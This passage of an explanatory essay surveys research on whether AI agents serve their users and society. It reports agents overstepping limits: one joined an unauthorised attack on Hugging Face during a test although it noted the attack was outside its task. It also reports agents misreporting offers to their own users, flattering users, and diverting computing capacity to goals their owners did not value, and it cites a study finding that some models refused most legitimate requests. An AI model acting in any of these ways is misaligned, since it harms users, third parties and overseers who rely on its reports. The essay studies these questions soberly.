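(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹),

where s is the proportion of beer given away and N is the size of the population. With ten members who give away half, this comes to about 0.2 per cent. Chassang therefore suggests a pragmatic version, whose followers share and enforce only when they are a large enough majority and otherwise act like selfish farms. If they share half their beer, two-thirds is a large enough majority. In the long run, the population then spends at least half its time with everyone following the pragmatic rule.

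He tested these ideas in simulations with 100 farms run by the language model gpt-6-luna. Each simulation lasted 100 rounds, and 40 farms changed hands in every round. The agents revised their own rules after each round, and each agent had a one-in-four chance of having one rule rewritten from scratch. The table gives averages over ten runs for each set of starting rules. All the farms began with a rule to return at least half their beer to humans, although the pragmatic farms could return 30 per cent when a partner didn't share.

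| Starting rules | Share of beer that went to humans | Total beer for humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and refuse partners who don't | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Sharing collapsed quickly when nobody enforced it. Refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed the decline, and the self-referential rule slowed it further, but that rule also blocked so many trades that humans got little extra beer. By the last 20 rounds, farms that started with any of the first three sets of rules were giving humans only about 6 per cent. The pragmatic version did better than the two stricter sets throughout, but it declined as well. Simulations with two other language models gave broadly similar results.

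Few agents turned openly selfish. The agents could keep only ten rules, which were also their only memory, and they needed space to record which seeds grew best. Their commitments to humans gradually weakened, became conditional, or were replaced by farming advice. The habit of refusing trades lasted longer than the generosity it was meant to protect. Chassang points out that there are many ways to weaken a principle and few ways to rediscover it once lost.

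He chose high rates of turnover and rewriting to save time and money, so the 100 rounds don't correspond to any particular number of months or years. The agents could also read each other's rules, which companies might not allow. People who use assistants today can still drop them, whereas the humans in this economy accept whatever beer arrives.

Chassang sees an early parallel in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents shared methods on an improvised message board, and later agents adopted an earlier agent's mistaken belief about how the test was scored. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but carried on because others were doing it, while another refused to take part. There is no sign that the successful agents made full copies of themselves, so the episode is evidence that bad ideas can spread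 between agents, but not that natural selection had begun.

### Environments that reward good conduct

Selection could also favour well-behaved systems if good behaviour gets them copied. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an agent that sometimes has to choose between finishing a task and following a rule. For example, a user may ask an assistant to send a document that the assistant should withhold.

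Suppose many copies of this assistant face the same choice. In 80 per cent of generations, the environment rewards every copy that sends the document, and in the other 20 per cent it rewards every copy that withholds it. Rewarded copies reproduce, and the rest disappear. If every copy always sends the document, they will all disappear the first time the environment rewards withholding it, which takes five generations on average.

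The family of copies grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent send the document and 20 per cent withhold it. Ann divided her bets on the weather the same way. Each copy is then right only 68 per cent of the time, less often than if it always sent the document, but some copies survive every verdict.

This result can help or harm people. Selection favours agents that never break a rule if the environment never rewards breaking it, but favours agents that always put the task first if an automated test checks only whether they finished it. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed environment can produce bad conduct as effectively as a well-designed one produces good conduct.

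The theory does not specify who does the selecting. It could be a training program that keeps the successful copies, a customer who gives the next job to the agent that did the last one well, or a platform that bans agents for breaking its rules. The theory therefore applies widely, but the result depends on who selects. If sellers decide which bargaining agents survive, for instance, they may favour agents that mislead buyers.

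The outcome also depends on whether copies are judged separately or together. If each customer judges only their own copy, and 80 per cent reward breaking the rule, the family grows fastest when every copy always breaks it. The other 20 per cent of customers then have no influence on what the assistant does. If a platform suspended every copy after finding one violation, all of them would be at risk, so the family would do better if its copies sometimes followed the rule. But if the platform suspended them only 20 per cent of the time, and the misbehaviour was rewarded the rest of the time, the most successful family would still misbehave in 80 per cent of cases.

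A developer might try to build in restraint by giving the agent a fixed formula for weighing tasks against rules. Brennan and colleagues show that if the formula gives the value of the task any weight, a valuable enough task can outweigh any rule. An assistant may then send a document that it should never share because the request is urgent enough. They prefer an agent that learns from what people have rewarded in each kind of situation. If the task was the rewarded choice in k out of n past cases, the agent puts the task first with probability

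(a + k) / (a + b + n),

where a and b represent its disposition before it had any experience.

With a and b both equal to 1, an agent that has seen 98 cases in which people never rewarded breaking a rule will break it 1 per cent of the time. If it then moves to a test that rewards only finished tasks, it will break the rule 10 per cent of the time after ten cases and half the time after 98. Long experience therefore protects against a complete reversal much better than against occasional violations, and an agent that forgets its earlier experience has less protection. Brennan and colleagues see a case for an absolute prohibition where one violation could be disastrous, although a mistaken prohibition is harmful too, because experience can't correct it.

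Unlike these copies, real systems aren't kept or discarded on a single verdict, and a company can bring back a model it has withdrawn. The paper's experiments used small neural networks, so they don't establish that large language models learn in the same way.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when approval depends on winning. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but stay true to the source material.

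For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. An audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini, said what they thought and chose the one they preferred. Under one training method, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. Under the other, it also learned to predict their comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. These were the results for training with comments:

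| Task | Model | Wins against its original version | Misleading or invented claims, before and after | Other misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6% → 1.9% |
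| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Misconduct increased on nine of the ten measures. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer invented claims after training. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, a trained model changed the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

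Training on the audience's choices alone had similar effects on average. It raised Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches to 1.4 per cent, the largest increase for that task, without any real gain in sales, as the model won only 50.1 per cent of its contests.

The trade-off is less clear than some of the headline figures suggest. El and Zou report a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different ways of training Llama. The 14 per cent rise was from about 23 misleading pitches to 27, out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, flagging 1.8 per cent in one check and 2.5 per cent in each of the other two, so the rise may be partly noise. The increase in invented claims in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49, is much more convincing.

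The measures vary in how closely they track dishonesty. For elections and social media, GPT-4o counted any figure that wasn't in the source as disinformation, even if the figure was true. Charged phrases such as "take back" counted as populism, though a candidate can use them without deceiving anyone. People checked 20 examples for each measure and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had missed several messages that encouraged unsafe acts.

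The results also depended on the audience. Many characters in the original audience came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, and populism and misleading sales pitches increased. But disinformation in election messages did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Competition for approval therefore doesn't increase every kind of misconduct, and which kinds it increases depends on what the audience likes.

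Real people also preferred the trained model's work in the one case El and Zou tested. They showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches by the original and trained Llama models, and these people chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This is close to the result with simulated customers. Each person made many choices, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 925 independent answers. People found the trained model's pitches more persuasive, but the test does not show whether they found the false claims persuasive.

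Neither the simulated customers nor the real ones bore the consequences of their purchases. A shopper who receives a plastic watch case instead of a silicone one can return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller next time. El and Zou accept that real users can check claims against other information and so might punish invented ones. Training on sales minus returns might make lies unprofitable, but only those that customers discover.

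The researchers in this experiment chose to train only on the audience's preferences. A company could also check for false claims during training and discard the messages that contain them. El and Zou encountered a deliberate safeguard when they tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

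## Whether users can tell a disloyal assistant from a poor one

In the booking example, a group B user who saw a loss of 6 could not tell a competent favouring assistant from an incompetent neutral one. Real users often have more information than a single score, but how much more depends on the task.

### What users can check

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can measure a table before buying it, but has to eat a restaurant meal to know whether it is good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. Car repair is the usual example. The driver can tell that the engine runs again, but not whether the mechanic needed to replace the part.

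*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes several ways to cheat in such markets. An expert may do too little to solve the problem, do more than necessary, or charge for work they didn't do. Customers usually notice only the first, because the problem is still there.

Many of the things people ask assistants to do are partly credence goods:

| Task | What the user can see | What usually stays hidden |
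|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Whether the program runs | Security holes, or code written only to pass the tests |
| Recommending a product | Whether the product is any good | Whether the assistant passed over a better or cheaper one |
| Bargaining | The final price | Whether the other side would have accepted a better offer |
| Giving medical advice | Whether the patient recovers | Whether she would have recovered anyway, or sooner with another treatment |

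Code that runs is the easiest of these to judge, and medical advice is probably the hardest. But in every case, a competent assistant could serve someone other than the user in ways that affect only the last column.

Making experts responsible for results doesn't solve this. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated a market in which language models played both customers and experts. Under one rule, experts had to fix the customer's problem but could charge for a major treatment when a minor one would do. They always overcharged, unless their instructions told them to dislike inequality. Every customer still went to an expert, because they were better off overpaying for a cure than going without one.

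### Shoppers who were steered

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people notice when an assistant is selling to them. They randomly designated a fifth of the e-books in a real catalogue as "sponsored", then asked 2,012 regular readers to choose a book from the catalogue. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

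| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

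The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across readers, with zero for those who noticed no bias. Only 22.3 per cent of readers reported any bias in the openly persuasive chat, and 14.6 per cent did when the model hid its aim. Those who noticed bias in the openly persuasive chat were usually right about which books it was promoting. Labels helped readers identify sponsored books, but the drop in the number who chose one was small enough to be due to chance.

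The readers may not have lost much. Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of their book, and those whom the assistant had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others. When readers learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. They may have been happy with the book or not known what they had missed. They also made just one choice, whereas a regular customer might notice the same publisher coming up repeatedly.

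### Bargaining with a weaker agent

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. They compared DeepSeek-R1, the strong agent, with three weaker ones in 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Against a strong seller, weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than a strong buyer did. Against a strong buyer, weaker sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less than a strong seller did. These are differences in price, so the sellers' profits would differ by a larger percentage.

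The models are old now, and the experiment had no human users, but it shows why a bad deal can look acceptable. As the buyer's agent, GPT-3.5 got an average discount of about 3 per cent off the listed price, compared with 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. A buyer who saw only the 3 per cent discount might well be pleased with it.

Participants in Anthropic's office market had a much better chance to notice the difference, because they saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, whereas an ordinary customer sees only one. Some gaps were large. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same stone for $35. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. Even so, people were only slightly more satisfied with deals by Opus agents, and chance could explain the difference. The fairness ratings are harder to interpret because the scale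 ran from unfair to one side to unfair to the other, so an average in the middle could result from unfair deals in both directions.

Even a careful user would struggle to detect a gap of this size from her own deals. Suppose a better agent saves her $2.50 per deal on average, but luck typically moves each price up or down by $10 (both numbers are invented). She would need about 130 deals with each agent before the gap was twice the typical error in her comparison. A marketplace that handles thousands of deals a day could detect the gap almost at once.

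Choosing the most capable model may not help either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in simulated supply negotiations, a more capable model did not necessarily get more for the buyer it represented, because greater capability led to more even splits. Users may also blame their own instructions for a poor result. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results varied more when agents bargained from people's written instructions than when people bargained for themselves. In Anthropic's market, though, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

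An agent can also mislead the person it represents. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some of them, another language model played a user who could talk to her agent but not read its messages to the other side. Agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3 per cent of games. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

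Agents that did this got no better or worse deals on average, so a user who judged only by the deal would not notice. A transcript of the negotiation would show the false offer but not the reason for it. Pan and colleagues consider this a failure rather than a tactic, and nothing suggests these agents were working for the other side. A user who caught her agent lying could therefore mistake a confused agent for a disloyal one.

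### Whose preferences an agent follows

A more direct test is to compare an agent's choices with those the user would have made. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent. One agent saw a person's choices and another saw only the instructions. Both then predicted that person's choices from 13 new pairs.

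The agent that saw the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, the one with the instructions 71 per cent, and one that knew nothing about the person 65 per cent. Over 13 decisions, the best-informed agent would match the user's choice between nine and ten times, and the uninformed one between eight and nine. Many choices are ones that almost anyone would make, so a user who finds that her assistant usually agrees with her has learned little about whether it is following her wishes.

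The participants also chose which of the two agents would act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56 per cent picked it, which is not clearly better than guessing. Most chose the agent they believed was better, but their beliefs were often wrong. The choice was hard because the agents' accuracy differed by less than half a question on average. A standard economic model fitted to each person's earlier choices was no more accurate than the agents, at 75 per cent, so the remaining mismatches don't necessarily reflect flaws in the agents.

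Shopping agents can also finish a task without doing what the user would have done. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), agents standing in for real shoppers completed their tasks and mostly matched people on whether to buy, but they chose different products. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that superficial cues easily swayed agents' choices. A seller who knows the right cues could get even a loyal agent to act against its user's interests without the provider's help.

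Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks what an analyst could learn if the agent made the same kinds of choices many times. In his model, the agent follows the user's preferences with probability α and its own the rest of the time. If u(x) is the value of option x to the user and v(x) its value to the agent, the agent chooses x with probability

α · u(x) / (sum of u over all the options) + (1 − α) · v(x) / (sum of v over all the options).

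Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance. The agent's alignment is how closely its preferences, v, resemble the user's, u. A compliant agent with quite different preferences behaves just like an aligned one, but a small fall in its compliance could do the user much more harm than the same fall in an aligned agent's compliance.

In this model, divided loyalty has a detectable effect on an agent's choices. Suppose hotels A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 1 to a traveller, but her agent values them at 1, 1 and 8 because C pays a commission. The agent follows her preferences 60 per cent of the time and its own the rest. When only A and B have rooms, it picks A 1.5 times as often as B. When C has rooms too, it picks A about 1.8 times as often as B, because it now mostly picks C when following its own preferences. If the traveller chose for herself, she would pick A twice as often as B in both cases.

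An analyst would need more than a thousand choices from each set of hotels to detect this shift reliably. Even then, the agent's choices alone would not show which preferences were the traveller's. An agent that follows her preferences 60 per cent of the time produces the same pattern as one that follows them 40 per cent of the time, if the two sets of preferences are swapped. The analyst would also need to see some of the traveller's own choices, and she makes fewer of those as she delegates more.

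### Users who get different answers

Users can detect some unequal treatment only by comparing their answers with those other people get. To find it, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compared 7,500 conversations between assistants and scripted users whose politics varied at random.

On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adapted its position to every kind of user, while Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and with almost nobody else. Grok sided with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. A liberal might reasonably conclude that Grok was even-handed, and a conservative might conclude that it shared their views.

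All six systems agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were able to adapt their answers to the user. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position with every user. Answers can depend on the language of the question as well as the user's politics. The audit cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 per cent in English.

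Agents may also treat richer users differently. The buyers' agents that Zhu and colleagues tested got smaller discounts when they had more money to spend. The highest and lowest average discounts differed by almost 9 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the test's rules, because a buyer with little money can complete a deal only at a low price. But agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first offer they could afford, though nobody had told them to bargain less hard for richer users.

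An auditor can detect unequal treatment with a method used to study job discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. One rejected applicant learns little, but the pattern across hundreds of applications can reveal a bias. Suppose that a shopping assistant recommends a sponsor's expensive phone contract to 30 per cent of people who never compare prices and 10 per cent of those who do. An auditor who sent in 100 scripted shoppers of each kind would expect about 30 such recommendations in the first group and 10 in the second, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

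A single score for political bias can miss this kind of difference. Grok 4.3 no longer sided with liberals on abortion, as Grok 3 had, but it still sided with conservatives. According to the audit, Grok's average position stayed flat despite this change.

Comparing users can show that an assistant treats them differently, but not whether the difference is unfair. A medical assistant, for example, should give different advice to a pregnant patient. Scripted users also have no history with the provider, which may have months of conversations with a real customer to draw on. Real customers could pool their records, but they would have to give up some privacy, and they differ in far more than politics or income.

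### Letting others judge

People who can't judge a surgeon or a mechanic often rely on someone who can. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) predict that people will do the same with AI agents, choosing among them with the help of reviews, benchmarks, recommendations from friends and other agents. They expect people to want agents that are capable, know their preferences and are faithful to them. Each of these sources is a better guide to some of those qualities than to others.

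Customer reviews measure satisfaction. People can learn from them that an assistant crashes or books the wrong day, but not that it caused a loss the reviewers didn't notice, and flattery may raise the score. Collecting more reviews reduces the effect of luck but not of shared ignorance. If a million customers rated deals as Anthropic's employees did, the two models would still get nearly the same score for fairness, although pooling the prices those customers paid would reveal the difference.

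Public leaderboards that rank models by the tasks they complete mainly measure competence. An expert reviewer can check more, such as whether code has security holes, but she still needs to see what the assistant rejected or concealed. Shahidi and colleagues note that people rightly worry about companies gaming benchmarks. But even a results score that nobody had gamed would have missed the false reports that Pan and colleagues found, because the agents that made those reports got deals as good as other agents did.

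A few tests now try to measure loyalty directly. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, gave 13 models private information about the person they represented and had another party try to extract it. In one case, an agent selling a used car had to keep the owner's minimum price of $12,000 secret. The test also included reasonable requests from the owner, so a model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

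Nine models failed less than a fifth of the tests, three failed more than half, and one was in between. The three worst models leaked secrets in only about 3 per cent of tests, but they refused or missed legitimate requests in 67 per cent. For the nine best, the figures were 12 and 14 per cent, and their leak rate rose to 18 per cent on new test cases. Li and Shi found that the methods they tried for reducing either leaks or refusals made the other worse.

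Users see refusals but seldom see leaks. If complaints and departures push companies to reduce refusals, users may get agents that are more pleasant to use but worse at keeping secrets.

The test is a useful start, but it has only 75 cases, and language models do most of the marking. Three of these models agreed on all of 60 transcripts, but Li and Shi had selected transcripts with clear verdicts. Li works for Pine AI, which has an interest in the subject because it sells agents that handle customers' phone disputes. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger test, with 10,298 examples of agents leaking information to opponents or being taken in by them. An agent can fail either test because it is inept or because it is disloyal.

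Neither test measures whether an assistant favours the company that supplies it. A model with a good score could still power a shopping assistant whose instructions tell it to promote a sponsor. Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference in how often their five models persuaded readers to choose sponsored books. The large differences came from the instructions, which a shop can change without changing the model. A ranking of models is therefore weak evidence of the loyalty of the products built on them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes an experiment in which buying agents chose from the same catalogue 1,000 times per product category, with the order of the products shuffled. A reviewer could test a shop's own assistant this way to see which brands it favours regardless of their position, though the results would hold only until the next update.

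The makers of rival assistants have a commercial reason to expose disloyalty in each other's products, and a user can easily get a second opinion. But two honest assistants will often disagree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quarter of shopping assistants favour a sponsor, and do so in one recommendation out of five. A loyal rival objects to every one of these, but it also disagrees with 30 per cent of honest recommendations because tastes differ. After a single objection, the chance that the user's assistant favours a sponsor rises from 25 per cent to about 33 per cent. Over 20 recommendations, the user should expect about nine objections if it favours a sponsor and six if it doesn't, which is still weak evidence. The rival may also have a sponsor of its own.

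A second opinion from a rival assistant works best when the rival can see the same options. It can compare two printers on sale in the same shop, but it can't rerun a negotiation to find out whether the seller would have accepted a lower price. Shahidi and colleagues warn that platforms may eventually require customers to use the platform's own agent, which would leave a rival with nothing to compare.

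## Whether the people harmed take part in the choice

A customer who could measure an assistant's loyalty exactly would still use the result to look after herself. Suppose 100 people in a town use assistants to book restaurant tables. An assistant can hold two tables for the same evening and cancel one at the last minute, which gives its user more choice. To use invented numbers, this benefits the user by 1 and harms the other 99 people by a total of 3, because they find fewer tables free. An assistant that does this is perfectly aligned with its user.

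If all 100 assistants hold a spare table, each person gains 1 from her own assistant and loses 3 because of everyone else's. They would all be better off if every assistant stopped, but someone who switches to an assistant that doesn't hold a spare table gives up the 1 and still loses the 3.

Better information can make this worse. Suppose people can't tell which assistants hold spare tables, and half of people use one that does. The average loss is then 1, compared with nobody holding a spare. If a reviewer publishes a reliable ranking of how well each assistant serves its own user, everyone switches to assistants that hold spares, and the average loss doubles to 2.

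As in the booking example, users who know about the harm will switch only if they care enough about strangers. Here, they must give strangers' losses more than a third of the weight they give their own. Some of the most direct evidence on how much people care comes from surveys about self-driving cars.

### Cars that protect their passengers

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about a car that must either kill its passenger or run over pedestrians. In the first of six online surveys, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

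The researchers then asked participants how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. When participants imagined riding with a family member, the median was 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice them both to save more people. For a car that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, the median was 50.

In another survey, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. They gave a program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, but only 33 for buying a car with it themselves. The survey had told them what each program would do, so their lower score for buying it didn't come from ignorance.

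Some evidence suggests that buyers would accept restraint. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) re-examines these results and points out that people who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred the one that minimised deaths, and that most cars carry only the driver. Many people may therefore be willing to take a risk themselves that they won't impose on their families. But a family usually buys one car for all its journeys, and may well choose it with the children in mind.

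None of these people gave up anything for restraint. In 2015, they answered hypothetical questions, for 25 cents a survey, about cars they couldn't buy. They may have exaggerated their concern for pedestrians, or had worries about an unfamiliar technology that would fade with experience. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the attitudes they found may not last.

Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring every car to minimise deaths, which would mean that nobody accepted the risk alone. Even when the sacrifice would save ten people, average support for enforcing it by law was about 40 out of 100. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

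Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law might increase deaths by delaying a safer technology. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could prevent up to 90 per cent of accidents. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars would reduce this to 100, and the law would reduce it to 90. If the law delayed their adoption by one year, 900 more people would die that year, and the law would take 90 years to save as many. Pedestrians in this example would be safer with selfish cars than with human drivers, and safest with unselfish cars.

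### Assistants that take the user's side

A person who has quarrelled with a friend may ask an assistant which of them was right. If the assistant flatters her, she may feel better and see no reason to apologise. The friend then gets no apology and has no say in her choice of assistant.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how often assistants do this and how it affects people. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case. Eleven language models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. Models released since then may flatter less.

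The researchers also ran experiments in which people received either approval or disapproval from an adviser. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in an expanded version of the paper, report three of these:

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on belief in being right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
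| Imagined dispute, with advice said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour. In their messages to the other person, 75 per cent of participants whose assistant had disapproved of their conduct apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose assistant had approved. Participants also preferred the approving assistant. In the first experiment and the live chat, they rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

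The percentages probably overstate the effect of flattery, because the experiments had no neutral adviser. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference may come from harsh advice making people more apologetic. Participants in the live chat also described their own disputes, and some may have owed nobody an apology. The imagined disputes are clearer because the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but participants were only imagining themselves as the writer.

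Users in these experiments knew less about what they were getting than the car buyers did. They often described the flattering assistant as objective or fair. They trusted advice less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might change their preferences if they could see that an assistant was flattering them.

People can still prefer a flattering assistant after comparing it with others. In the 2026 paper *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with a flattering assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering assistant received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them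 best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

But 45 per cent chose one of the other two, and those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to value its objectivity. Some users will evidently give up flattery if they lose nothing else. They may do so to get better advice for themselves, in which case the friend benefits by chance. The experiment didn't test whether anyone would pay more for an assistant that considered the other person's side.

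A flattered user may eventually suffer too, if she loses friends who tire of waiting for an apology. This could give her a reason to switch assistants, but she would first have to connect the lost friendships with advice she liked. Companies that train assistants on users' immediate approval will tend to reinforce the flattery. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that market forces alone will fix the problem.

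### A victim of agents that nobody bought

The July 2026 attack harmed Hugging Face, which could not have protected itself by choosing a different assistant. OpenAI's customers had not chosen the attacking agents either, because the agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's sales after the attack are therefore weak evidence of whether customers would tolerate such conduct in a product. Customers who kept paying may not have heard about the attack, or may have thought it had nothing to do with the assistant on their phones, and those who left may have found a cheaper one. A customer who wanted to punish the company would have had to give up a product that had served her well, and her departure alone would have made almost no difference to its income.

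Pinter uses the attack as an example of how an AI agent's unauthorised actions can damage systems outside the firm that runs it. He uses a model to examine whether market prices can limit such damage when nobody, including the firm's owner, directly controls the agent.

### How wages restrain an agent

The owner in Pinter's model knows exactly what the firm's AI agent values but cannot enforce how it uses the firm's computing capacity. Out of a total capacity A, the agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to a task that the owner does not value. It chooses b to make the following as large as possible:

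m(X) · Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work. The other term is the agent's score on the diverted task, where ψ measures how much the agent values the score and b₀ controls how quickly extra diversion stops adding to it. X is the total capacity that agents divert across all firms, and m(X) is the share of income people can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits everyone.

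The more capacity agents divert, the more likely the disaster becomes. If a fraction ρ of income survives it and ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion, then

m(X) = 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − e^(−ξX)).

The agent diverts capacity until the expected profit it gives up matches what it gains in score. After wages have adjusted, this means

m(X) · γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b),

where Y is total output and γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful capacity rises by 1 per cent.

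Suppose that γ is 0.2, workers receive 40 per cent of output, and agents divert half of all capacity. Leaving the disaster aside, output falls by 13 per cent, and wages fall by the same proportion because the number of workers is fixed. An extra unit of useful capacity is then worth 74 per cent more than before. If wages had stayed the same, scarcity alone would have made it worth 59 per cent more, so the fall in wages accounts for the rest of the increase.

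Workers bear some of the losses that come with this restraint on agents. Owners lose the same proportion of their profits, but they chose to install the agents, while the workers in the model had no say in that choice. A market can therefore limit diversion without protecting the people diversion makes poorer.

Lower diversion doesn't guarantee that workers are better off, either. In another version of the model, AI takes over more tasks, so the share that need workers falls from 65 to 55 per cent. Useful AI work becomes more rewarding as a result, and diversion drops from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity. Output rises by about 5 per cent, but wages fall by about 11 per cent.

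### How a shared risk weakens the restraint

The shared risk weakens this restraint because a disaster would reduce profits, through m(X), but not the agent's score. If a disaster reduced both in the same proportion, the risk would not encourage diversion.

Pinter gives an example in which a disaster would destroy 99 per cent of income. It has three equilibria, where agents divert exactly as much as everyone expects. His formulas imply the following risks and levels of output:

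| Share of capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| About 3% | 14% | 99% |
| About 35% | 83% | 92% |
| About 87% | 99% | 66% |

The agents value the same things in all three cases. If they expect little diversion, they expect profits to last, so useful work is worth doing. If they expect a great deal, future profits are worth so little that the score becomes more attractive. The middle equilibrium is unstable, because if agents there start to expect slightly more diversion, their choices push the economy towards the highest level of diversion, and if they expect slightly less, towards the lowest.

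An agent may also value the wrong thing without acting on it. With the other numbers in this example unchanged, no agent diverts anything if ψ is below about 0.017. Between about 0.017 and 0.020, the economy may have either no diversion or a lot. Above about 0.027, only the high-diversion outcome remains. A small change in what agents value can therefore cause a large change in what they do, even after years of good conduct.

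Pinter proves that there is only one equilibrium if

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1.

The left side is about 1.7 in the example. It would be about 0.86 if a disaster destroyed half of income instead of 99 per cent, and the economy could then settle at only one level of diversion. An economy that fails the condition may still have only one equilibrium.
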